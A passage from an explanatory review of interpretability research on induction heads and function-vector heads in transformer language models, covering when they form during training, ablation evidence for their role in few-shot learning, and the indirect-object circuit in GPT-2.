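| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 (the paper gives both) | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The first head repeats names, phrases and whole sentences that appeared earlier. The second also helps with translation. When Olsson and colleagues gave the model the same sentence in English, French and then German, this head attended from the translation to the word in the earlier version whose translation should come next. Its copying score is low, and it does not always raise the logit of the correct translation directly. They guess that later layers process its output further.

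The third head matches patterns of meaning. The researchers wrote lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a color and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the same type, compared with about 25% if it were spread evenly over all the earlier lines. The head often ignored lines that shared a word with the current one but not its type.

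All three heads also performed ordinary induction on random tokens. The fifth argument may explain why. An induction head attends to an earlier position whose previous token matches the current one. If earlier layers have given "temple" and its French translation similar representations, the head could match the two words in the same way. It would then act like a nearest-neighbor algorithm, which finds the most similar earlier case and predicts a similar outcome.

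For small models without MLPs, this argument rests on an analysis of the weights, and Olsson and colleagues saw no other mechanism in the two-layer model that would explain its in-context learning. For the large model, the argument is a hypothesis, because they could not work out how the translation and pattern-matching heads operated, and three chosen examples cannot show how much in-context learning such heads account for.

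### Does the evidence extend to large models?

The sixth argument is that nothing visibly changes as the models get larger. Every model with more than one layer went through the abrupt improvement, formed induction heads and ended with a similar token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues asked why these measurements would show no sign of a change if large models used a different mechanism.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades its evidence for two claims: that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, and that they account for most of it. For small models without MLPs, it rates the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For small models with MLPs, it rates the evidence as causal for both claims, but strong for the first and medium for the second. For large models, it rates the evidence for both claims as medium, with correlational and mechanistic evidence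 for the first and only correlational evidence for the second.

Olsson and colleagues' sixth argument depends on whether their measurements would reveal a change if there were one, and the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text may not. It was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model, even though the larger model predicts text much better. They found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which this measure leaves out. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the two models work in the same way. Later work on few-shot accuracy, a different measure, has drawn attention to function-vector heads.

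Some of the continuity could also come from how Anthropic trained the models. Olsson and colleagues studied only one training run of each model, and all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order. They retrained the small models on a dataset of only books and saw the same abrupt change, which makes it less likely that one particular dataset was responsible. They did not do this for the large models.

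The location of induction heads also changed as the models grew. They formed in the last layer of the small models without MLPs, and mostly in the second-to-last layer of the five- and six-layer models with MLPs. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most of them formed in the first half. This leaves many more layers that can use or change what the heads write, but it doesn't mean the mechanism is different. Models with more than 16 layers also had a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads found the token that induction would predict and made it less likely.

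Olsson and colleagues thought the most plausible alternative was that other kinds of composed heads form in the same window. A composed head depends on the output of an earlier head, and an induction head is one example. Larger models have more heads and could form many other such combinations. Above a certain size, these might together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. Timing evidence could not separate the two explanations, since all of these heads would appear together.

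### One behaviour, more than one mechanism

Induction heads in large models may not work the same way as those in two-layer models. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's researchers defined the term twice, first as a mechanism in two-layer models and then as a behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head that meets the second definition could rely on a more complicated combination of earlier heads. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues wrote that induction heads in large models were also built on previous-token heads, but the 2022 paper says that its researchers still could not reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLPs.

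GPT-2 provides a concrete example of the problem. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some of its induction heads use positions instead of shifted keys. In the sequence "red lamp seven red", this would work as follows:

1. At the second "red", a head in an earlier layer attends to the first "red" and copies its position, which is 1.
2. The induction head uses this information in its query and moves the position forward by one, from 1 to 2.
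3. It attends to position 2 and copies "lamp".

The result is the same as in the two-layer model, but the intermediate steps differ. In the two-layer model, the earlier head records at each position which token came before it, and the induction head uses this to search for a match. In this version, the earlier head finds the match, and the induction head only moves one place forward. Both versions could get a perfect prefix-matching score.

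The difference seems to come from how the models represent positions. GPT-2 adds positional information to the residual stream, where later heads can read it. Anthropic's models did not, so they could not use this mechanism. If both mechanisms are common, induction heads fit weak universality better than strong universality. Transformers would tend to learn to continue repeated sequences, but their design would affect how they do it.

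The behavioural definition also covers heads that behave differently on more complicated text. In "red lamp seven red fork two red", for example, a head could attend to either "lamp" or "fork", since both have followed "red". Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, studied such cases in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some of its induction heads favoured the most recent candidate and others the first, while some also used the words before the repeated token to choose.

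Researchers outside Anthropic have found heads that meet the behavioural definition in models from other developers. In a second comment published with the 2022 paper, Tom Lieberum of the University of Amsterdam reported likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly starting around the middle layers. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, one head attended to the expected word for almost every token in a repeated paragraph. These observations do not establish which mechanism produces the behaviour.

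### Induction signatures in three other models

Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, looked for induction without trying to identify individual heads. Luick tested GPT-2 XL, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on a list of 64 random tokens followed by the same list. Luick then shrank one token's vector at the input, typically by 5%, and measured how much the residual stream changed at every later position and after every layer.

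A small change to the first "lamp" in "red lamp seven red lamp seven" will affect the second "lamp", three positions later, if a head simply connects identical words. If the model performs induction, the change will instead affect the second "red", two positions later, where the model uses the first "lamp" to predict the next word. For a repeated list of 64 tokens, induction should therefore move the largest effect from 64 positions later to 63.

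All three models showed this shift. For small changes, the response grew in proportion to the change, so the result did not depend on the exact size chosen. But shifted keys and position-based induction would both bring information about "lamp" to the second "red", so the signature does not distinguish between the two mechanisms. Luick also tested only random tokens. Because the three models are similar in size, the study extends the evidence more to other developers' models than to larger ones.

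In Gemma-2-2B, the shift took place mostly between about layers 15 and 20 of 26. In GPT-2 XL, it was smooth and more spread out, from roughly layer 15 to layer 30 of 48. In Llama-3.2-3B, the largest effect moved back and forth several times in the early layers before settling at 63 positions.

Luick also found that attention and MLPs contributed almost equally to the induction signal across Gemma-2-2B as a whole. An account based only on a previous-token head and an induction head would therefore probably leave out much of how Gemma processes repeated text.

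## When attention heads form in models of different sizes

In Anthropic's 2022 study, induction heads formed within the first few billion tokens of training in every model with more than one layer. But Anthropic trained its models in similar ways, and researchers have since varied the training setup to find out what determines when the heads form.

### Batch size and context length

At each training update, the model processes a batch of text sequences, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. The batch size, B, is the number of sequences in a batch, and the context length, C, is the number of tokens in each sequence.

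Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained transformers with many combinations of B and C, ranging from 2 layers and 50 million parameters to 24 layers and 350 million. For each model, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head. The score stayed near zero, rose steeply and then levelled off, so they fitted three straight lines to the curve and took the first bend as the point where induction heads emerge. They also included six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, bringing the total to 35.

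With larger batches and longer contexts, the heads emerged after fewer updates. In a model trained on 16 sequences of 64 tokens at a time, they emerged after about 20,000 updates, or about 20 million tokens. In one trained on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens at a time, they emerged after about 800 updates, or about 430 million tokens.

The number of updates, U, roughly follows this formula:

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), where T = e^13.26 ≈ 574,000

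Each update covers B × C tokens, so multiplying by B × C gives the number of tokens, N:

N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Doubling the batch size means about 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. Doubling the context length means about 35% fewer updates but 30% more tokens.

Model size does not appear in the formula. When Aoyama and colleagues included it as a third predictor, its exponent was −0.003 and not statistically significant (p = .966). Without model size, the predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlated at .986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

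That correlation slightly overstates the formula's accuracy, because the predicted and observed values both include the number of tokens per update, which varied greatly between runs. In a harder test, predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation. That is still a good result for a formula based on two settings that developers choose before training starts.

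The evidence on model size is weaker than the p-value might suggest. The results rule out a large effect of size in the range tested, but not a modest one. The 95% confidence interval for the size exponent runs from −0.13 to 0.125, so a model ten times larger might need anywhere from about 26% fewer updates to 33% more. Also, every model above 350 million parameters was a Pythia model, and the Pythia models all share one batch size and context length.

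### Checking the formula on Pythia

Pythia's developers used batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each. The formula gives:

N ≈ 574,000 × 1,024^0.63 × 2,048^0.38 ≈ 574,000 × 78.8 × 18.1 ≈ 0.82 billion tokens

At about 2.1 million tokens per update, this is about 390 updates.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, had put the point of emergence for Pythia at about 2 billion tokens. Most of the gap probably comes from how the two studies define emergence. The formula predicts when the score starts to rise, while the earlier study used the first saved copy of the model whose score had passed a threshold. According to *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the next copy saved after update 512 (about 1.1 billion tokens) is from update 1,000 (about 2.1 billion), so a model that passed the threshold at update 600 would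 count as passing it at 2.1 billion tokens.

The Pythia models were among the 35 used to fit the formula, so this is not an independent test of it. The exponents are also uncertain. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their training setups with three seeds each, the average batch-size exponent for the number of updates changed from −0.37 to −0.47. With the averages from those runs, the formula would put head formation in Pythia at about 0.7 billion tokens.

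Either way, the change doesn't always happen at 2 billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox saw it at around 64 million tokens in small GPT-2 models they trained.

### Why text leads models to learn induction

An induction head is useful only if text repeats itself. Aoyama and colleagues measured repetition in two ways. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before.

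In the sequence "red lamp seven two fork cup red lamp fork cup", the last four of the ten words are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second "red" is followed by "lamp" and the second "fork" by "cup", just as the first ones were. The second "lamp" is followed by "fork" instead of "seven", and nothing follows the second "cup". Two of the four repeats continue as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

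The researchers generated artificial text with different values of each, using word-pair statistics from web pages, and trained 60 small models on it. Reliability mattered more than frequency. Models formed induction heads when the frequency was 0.1 and the reliability 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped, even though the number of repeated pairs was the same. The following curve marks where they would expect a model's best prefix-matching score to be one half:

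reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

If 10% of tokens are repeats, the reliability has to be about 0.37. If 90% are repeats, 0.16 is enough.

Repetition was not always enough to produce a head with a high prefix-matching score. In another set of artificial texts, each word was statistically independent of the one before it, apart from the imposed repetition. No head scored high on these texts, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Some other measures did show induction-like behaviour, and Aoyama and colleagues could not explain the difference.

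They also trained models on real web text, selecting sequences to vary how many contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster but had no significant effect on when the rise began. The start seems to depend mainly on how much text the model sees per update, while repetition affects how strongly the heads develop and whether they form at all.

Ordinary text is repetitive. In passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, Pythia's training data, an average of 67% of tokens are repeats, with a reliability of about 0.53. For the web text in these experiments, the figures are 46% and 0.14, and the models still formed induction heads. Any transformer with two or more layers that trains on long passages of text would therefore benefit from learning induction, whatever its size. This may be why induction heads appear in so many models, and it suggests that circuits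 for rarer patterns in text may appear in fewer.

A longer context can also slow learning. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* analyses a simplified two-layer model that reads a list of item-label pairs, then has to give the label for one of the items. The time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the number of pairs, so doubling the list makes learning take about four times as long. Before training, the model spreads its attention over the whole list, so a longer list weakens the signal it learns from.

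In this task, a longer list only makes the right label harder to find. In real text, a longer context also provides more predictions per update and more repeated pairs, which seem to outweigh the added difficulty at first. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the trend reverses at their longest contexts, but they were unsure what caused this or whether it is systematic. So the formula may not apply to models trained on much longer sequences.

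### Previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia

Trott studied the timing of previous-token heads, the other half of the basic induction circuit, in Pythia models with 14 million, 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters. There were nine seeds of each size. Trott ran every model on ten English stories, using 16 saved copies that came mostly from the first 1,000 updates. For each head, Trott calculated the average share of attention that went from each token to the one before it:

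R = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summing from i = 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the previous token. A head that always attended to the previous token would score 1.

In all four sizes, the highest score of any head began to climb at around 1,000 updates, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the number of updates explained 95% of the variation across all the models. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

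The heads were less consistent in where they formed. In the 14-million-parameter model, they appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and their relative depth varied between model sizes.

In larger models, attention also started rising slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak. These differences were small but statistically significant. The earlier start may be a result of the faster rise. Trott defined the start as the first point where attention was rising faster than a threshold rate, averaged over a range of thresholds, so a model with a steeper rise could pass the higher thresholds sooner even if its rise began at the same time. Larger models also have more heads, which gives them more chances to produce one with a very high score.

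Trott measured only where the heads attended, not whether they supply information to induction heads.

### Do the two studies disagree?

Aoyama and colleagues found no significant effect of model size, while Trott found that heads start forming earlier in larger models. The two results are compatible. The researchers studied different heads and defined the start of the rise differently. Aoyama and colleagues also compared training setups in which emergence ranged from about 20 million tokens to several hundred million, so a slight effect of size would be hard to detect. Trott could detect slight differences much more easily, with a fixed batch size and context length and nine runs of each size. The confidence interval in Aoyama and colleagues' study includes effects of up to about 26% fewer updates for a tenfold increase in size.

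The formula implies that induction heads start to form in Pythia at about 390 updates, while Trott puts previous-token heads at around 1,000. This order is puzzling because one might expect previous-token heads to form first if induction heads rely on them. The different definitions may explain it, but this is hard to check because Pythia has no saved copies between updates 512 and 1,000.

The previous-token step can also come last. In the simplified model in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, the final layer first learns to output what the second attention layer retrieves. The second layer then learns to find the matching item, and the first layer learns to attend to the previous token only after that. The second layer can start early because an untrained first layer attends a little to every earlier position, which gives the second layer a faint trace of the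 previous token. The proof assumes all weights start at zero, so it may not describe Pythia.

### What shared timing can prove

Models of different sizes might form heads at the same time because they are learning the same mechanism, or because their training is so similar. If two models are trained on the same data in the same order, any pattern that is easy to learn from the first billion tokens becomes available to both at once, and each could learn it in a different way.

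The order of the data is not a good explanation for the similar timing in Trott's models. Van der Wal and colleagues, who trained the extra seeds, varied both the starting weights and how the text was shuffled into batches, and the timing still agreed. But all of these models used the same dataset, batch size and context length. If the timing of previous-token heads depends on batch size and context length, as it does for induction heads, we would expect it to be similar across sizes anyway.

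*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) provides a clearer example of models that share timing but not components. The researchers trained six seeds each of a Pythia-style transformer and two other kinds of language model, Mamba and RWKV, which process text without attention heads. All three had between 130 million and 169 million parameters and were trained on the same sequences at the same updates.

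The predictions of all three models first came to resemble the overall frequencies of words, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences. From update 80 onwards, the probabilities that any two models gave to the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when one was a transformer and the other was not. The study measured behaviour broadly and did not look for induction in particular. Still, the models went through the same stages at the same time, and the transformer's attention heads cannot be the cause in all three.

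Within one transformer, different mechanisms can form on the same schedule. Aoyama and Wilcox also tracked heads that follow grammatical links, such as the link between a verb and its object. Changing the batch size shifted when these heads appeared, much as it did for induction heads. Several other kinds of head, including the name-mover heads described later, form in Pythia between about 2 and 10 billion tokens. So forming at the same time does not show that two heads do the same job.

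Models that develop on the same schedule can also end up behaving differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers that Pythia models trained with different random seeds gave to multiple-choice science questions. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near update 1,000, when many of these heads were forming. By update 10,000 it had fallen to about 0.5, where it stayed for the rest of training.

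Timing is better evidence when researchers change part of a mechanism and predict how the timing will change. Anthropic's smeared-key experiment did this by removing the need for a previous-token head, after which in-context learning appeared earlier in two-layer models. Aoyama and colleagues changed the training recipe instead. Their formula therefore helps researchers choose which saved copies of a model to examine, but researchers still have to test what the heads do.

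## Which heads drive few-shot learning as models grow

Induction heads form in transformers of many sizes, but a model may not rely on them much. Researchers have tested how much these heads matter for few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. The main alternative explanation is that few-shot learning depends on function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task the examples demonstrate.

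### How researchers find function-vector heads

A prompt might list pairs of opposites, such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", and end with "big:". The answer, "small", does not appear in the prompt, so the model cannot copy it. Two groups of researchers, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, independently found that models form a compact vector that represents the task. Adding this "function vector" to the model's computation on a different prompt can make the model give opposites even when that prompt contains no examples.

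To find the heads that produce this vector, researchers test one head at a time:

1. They run the model on many correct prompts for a task and average the head's output at the end of the prompt. This keeps what the prompts have in common and removes most of what is specific to each one.
2. They shuffle the answers within each prompt, so that "hot" might be followed by "short". The words and format stay the same, but the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
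3. They run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace the head's output with the average from the first step, and measure how far the right answer recovers.

The head's function-vector score is:

score = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, output replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

For example, if the probability of "small" rises from 5% to 12%, the score on that prompt is 0.07. Researchers average the scores over many prompts and tasks. This score measures a head's effect on the answer, while the prefix-matching score for induction heads only measures where a head attends.

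### Removing each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They classified the top 2% of each model's heads by induction score as induction heads, and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. No head belonged to both groups in seven of the models, and the overlap was 5% to 15% in the other five.

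However, the two scores are correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing the top 10% of heads by induction score also removes many function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads by score alone, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. As they removed more heads, the effect approached that of removing function-vector heads.

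Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the ablations, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. They used mean ablation to remove between 1% and 20% of each model's heads. The test prompts each had 10 examples and came from 19 tasks they had not used to score the function-vector heads.

In the 70-million-parameter model, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as removing function-vector heads. The gap between the two widened with model size. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably, while removing induction heads had about as little effect as removing random heads.

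Yin and Steinhardt see this as a challenge to strong universality. Induction scores were similar across model sizes, so large models still had induction heads, but their few-shot accuracy no longer depended on those heads.

The evidence is weakest for the smallest model, Pythia 70M. It has only 48 attention heads, so the top 2% is about one head. Its function-vector scores were also very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small for function-vector heads to develop. Across models, the scores did not rise steadily with size. They were highest in Pythia 1B and 1.4B and low in Llama 2 7B, so only the ablations show the trend.

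The selection method also gives function-vector heads an advantage. The researchers chose these heads because they raise the probability of the right answer on few-shot prompts, but chose induction heads because of where they attend in random text. Tests on separate tasks show that the function-vector heads are useful beyond the tasks used to identify them, but do not remove this advantage.

Removing a group of heads can also have a small overall effect even when removing only some of them would have a larger one. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied candidate function-vector heads in Pythia 410M, 1B and 1.4B. The models had to infer a hidden rule from four labelled pairs of numbers. Some heads supported the right label and others opposed it. Removing the opposing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across two kinds of rule and all three models.

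In one test of Pythia 410M, removing the supporting heads reduced the right label's advantage by 0.25 nats, and removing the opposing heads increased it by 0.29. Removing both groups had almost no net effect. Similar cancellation could be happening among the induction heads that looked no more important than random ones, although Wang did not study those. Some heads also changed roles between tasks, so a score averaged over many tasks could understate how much a head matters on a single task.

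### Why the measure changes the verdict

Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, but they measured it by the token-loss difference. When Yin and Steinhardt used both measures on the same models, they got different rankings:

| Measure | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy | At 70 million parameters, both kinds of head matter about equally | Function-vector heads matter more, and above 1 billion parameters removing induction heads is about as harmless as removing random ones |
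| Token-loss difference | Below 160 million parameters, neither kind matters much more than random heads | Above 345 million parameters, induction heads matter more, but the gap narrows with size |

One reason is that the measures depend on different abilities. Names and phrases recur in ordinary text, so a model that can copy them has more text to copy from at the 500th token than at the 50th. Copying helps less in a few-shot prompt if the answer has not appeared earlier in the prompt.

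The token-loss difference is also a subtraction, so it misses damage that is the same at both positions. Suppose a researcher removes two groups of heads from a model in turn, with these invented results:

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Group A removed | 3.30 | 2.90 | 0.40 |
| Group B removed | 3.05 | 2.75 | 0.30 |

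Removing group A does more damage at both positions, but only removing group B changes the token-loss difference.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) applied Yin and Steinhardt's ablation method to newly trained models. In their standard 3-billion-parameter model, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but reduced the token-loss difference less.

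They also measured how much the loss at each position increased after removing 9% of the heads. The increase from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off after the early tokens, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing. In the standard model, removing function-vector heads still raised the loss more at late positions, even though induction heads looked more important by token-loss difference.

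Few-shot performance improved during training, but the token-loss difference fell because the models' predictions improved more for early tokens than for later ones. A low token-loss difference therefore does not mean that a model is bad at learning from examples. Olsson and colleagues' evidence still supports the idea that induction heads help models use a longer text to predict what comes next, but it does not establish which heads drive few-shot learning.

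### Do induction heads turn into function-vector heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training, using eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens. The function-vector heads' scores kept rising until the end of training.

Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores were similar to those of the heads that remained induction heads, but their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed from function-vector heads into induction heads.

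The first of two conjectures is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. A model would learn the simpler induction mechanism first, and training would later turn some of those heads into function-vector heads, which are more useful for few-shot tasks. This fits the order in which the heads appear and the direction in which they change. It also fits the rise in few-shot accuracy, which began at about the same time as induction heads formed, long before function-vector heads appeared. Induction may therefore have contributed to few-shot learning early in training even if it contributes little in the finished model.

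But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so an induction stage does not seem necessary for every head. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tests this further with HAPAX, a model whose training discouraged simple copying. HAPAX still developed function-vector heads, and ablations showed they mattered for few-shot tasks that required more than copying. Removing just the two strongest previous-token heads brought a normally trained model's accuracy close to zero, whereas HAPAX lost accuracy more gradually. Function-vector heads therefore do not seem to require strong copying, although a weaker form of induction could still have helped them develop.

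The second conjecture is that the heads that seem to change perform several functions at once. A head might keep performing induction while also encoding the task, and its induction score would fall because its attention is now divided. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing function-vector heads without high induction scores still hurts few-shot accuracy, which would be surprising if the useful heads had to combine both mechanisms.

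This objection is weaker than it appears because the exclusion spared only the top 2% of heads by induction score. A function-vector head at the 93rd percentile could still have been removed, and it might perform a fair amount of induction. The first conjecture is better supported as a description of the way many heads develop, but the evidence does not show that function-vector heads need induction heads to form. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

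### Tasks that do depend on induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova had reached a very different conclusion a year earlier in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). They studied two fairly large models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the models had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated two letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

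The researchers removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and ran matched-random controls. With 10 examples in the prompt, accuracy on the repeated-letter task was as follows:

| Model | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
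| InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |

Crosbie and Shutova found the same effect with words when they asked the models to classify pairs by category, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The test pairs used words that had not appeared together in the examples, so the models could not answer by copying a pair exactly. In a harder version with four labels, removing 3% of induction heads lowered InternLM2-20B's accuracy from 77.3% to 41.3%, while removing random heads instead lowered it to 73.1%.

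Removing induction heads also reduced how much the models gained from examples on most of the ordinary language tasks tested. For example, when Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, removing 1% of induction heads cut this gain by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%.

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why their results differ from earlier work: the measure of in-context learning, the size of the models, and the correlation between induction heads and function-vector heads. The first two do not apply to Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy in models of 8 and 20 billion parameters. The third does, because they did not exclude function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads. Some of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from heads that score highly as both types.

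Crosbie and Shutova also tested a specific behavior of these heads by blocking only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, blocking this pattern in 1% of heads lowered accuracy on the repeated-letter task to 65.3%, nearly as much as removing the heads did. In InternLM2-20B, blocking it in 3% of heads hurt performance more than removing them did.

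These heads needed to attend to earlier tokens. But the blocked tokens included the labels in the examples, and a function-vector head might also need those labels to identify the task. The experiment therefore does not show whether the heads were copying a label or identifying the task.

The choice of tasks probably matters too. "Foo" and "Bar" both appear in the prompt, so an induction head could directly promote the right one, but several of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as translating a word, require an answer that is not in the examples. Crosbie and Shutova also note that their ablations cannot rule out other mechanisms working alongside induction.

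Induction heads matter even more when the whole task is to continue a repeating sequence. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They arranged a small set of random tokens in several fixed orders and repeated these orders in a shuffled sequence. The same token could be followed by a different one in each order, so the model had to use the preceding tokens to tell which order it was in.

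Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced the 0.5B and 1.5B models to chance accuracy. The 3B model also became much less accurate but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the three models.

Larger models may have additional ways to continue such sequences, but three models from one family are weak evidence for a trend. The 3B model might also have relied on heads that the test for induction heads missed. Saanum and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on four models from other developers or generations, but not this ablation. The result is also compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's, because induction heads by definition continue repeated sequences, which is not a few-shot task.

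### Model size and training method

The ablations by Kapl and colleagues are a useful replication on new models, but the largest had only 3 billion parameters, so they do not extend Yin and Steinhardt's trend to larger models. Their more novel result is that the training method can change how much a model relies on induction heads, even at about the same size.

Researchers compared a standard 36-layer model with two alternatives. One started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly copying a block of layers. The other ran the same block of eight layers twice, which gave it fewer parameters. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. When the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, both alternatives lost more few-shot performance than the standard model. Function-vector heads still mattered more than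 induction heads for few-shot tasks in all three models.

In the model that grew, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. Copying layers early in training evidently spread induction heads through the network. Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

A model's size is also a poor predictor of how it uses the examples in its prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested 17 models on a task with made-up words. A prompt might define "-or" as the ending for "big", "-um" for "one" and "-nak" for "many", then show that "big one zud" is "zud-or-um". A model that applies the definitions should answer "wug-or-nak" when asked for "big many wug", while one that copies the nearest example will answer "wug-or-um".

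Six models strongly favored the copied answer, eight strongly favored the correct one, and three fell in between. Pythia 12B copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions. Yang and colleagues did not compare induction heads with function-vector heads, but their results are a reason to be cautious about Yin and Steinhardt's trend, which is based on 12 models, 7 of them from the Pythia family.

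### Induction based on meaning

Part of the dispute is over what counts as an induction head. Olsson and colleagues had already suggested that some of these heads match words by meaning. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found such heads in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They prompted each model with sentences that had arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, then had it label a new sentence.

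In the middle layers, one set of heads writes the class of each example sentence into the residual stream at its label. Later heads, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare the new sentence's class with these stored classes and copy the label that matches. The two steps resemble a previous-token head and an induction head, except that the match is between sentence classes instead of identical tokens. In Qwen3-4B, removing 20 readers reduced the correct label's advantage by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

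The standard induction test would have been a poor way to find this circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the 16 heads with the highest induction scores increased the correct label's advantage by about 1 nat, because those heads had been keeping the reader heads' attention away from the labels. Ordinary induction heads can therefore be unimportant for a few-shot task, or even interfere with it, while other heads solve it by a similar method.

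Gao and Gao found the same types of component in models from one family ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their three main models used the same overall method but differed in how much individual heads contributed. In Qwen3-4B, two heads accounted for about 40% of the effect of changing the new sentence's class, whereas in the other two models many heads contributed to this step.

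## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 and Pythia

Most of the evidence so far concerns one or two types of attention head at a time. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small links several types in a chain, so finding it in a second model would be stronger evidence that mechanisms recur. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit in 2022, and other researchers have since looked for it in GPT-2 Medium and several sizes of Pythia.

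### How the circuit works in GPT-2 small

The task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, rather than "John", its subject. Wang and colleagues generated prompts like this from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, so the right name was typically about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

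One way to solve the task is to list the names, rule out the one that appears twice and output the other. The circuit does roughly this in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads provide the same information by another route. With the help of previous-token heads, they attend to "went", the word after the first "John".
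2. At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John" and bring this information to the end of the sentence.
3. Three name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to the earlier names and copy what they find. The signal from the S-inhibition heads steers them away from "John", so on average 59% of their attention goes to "Mary".

In a repeated sequence, the induction heads would normally raise the probability of "went", but in this circuit later heads use their output to detect that a name has been repeated and to locate its first mention.

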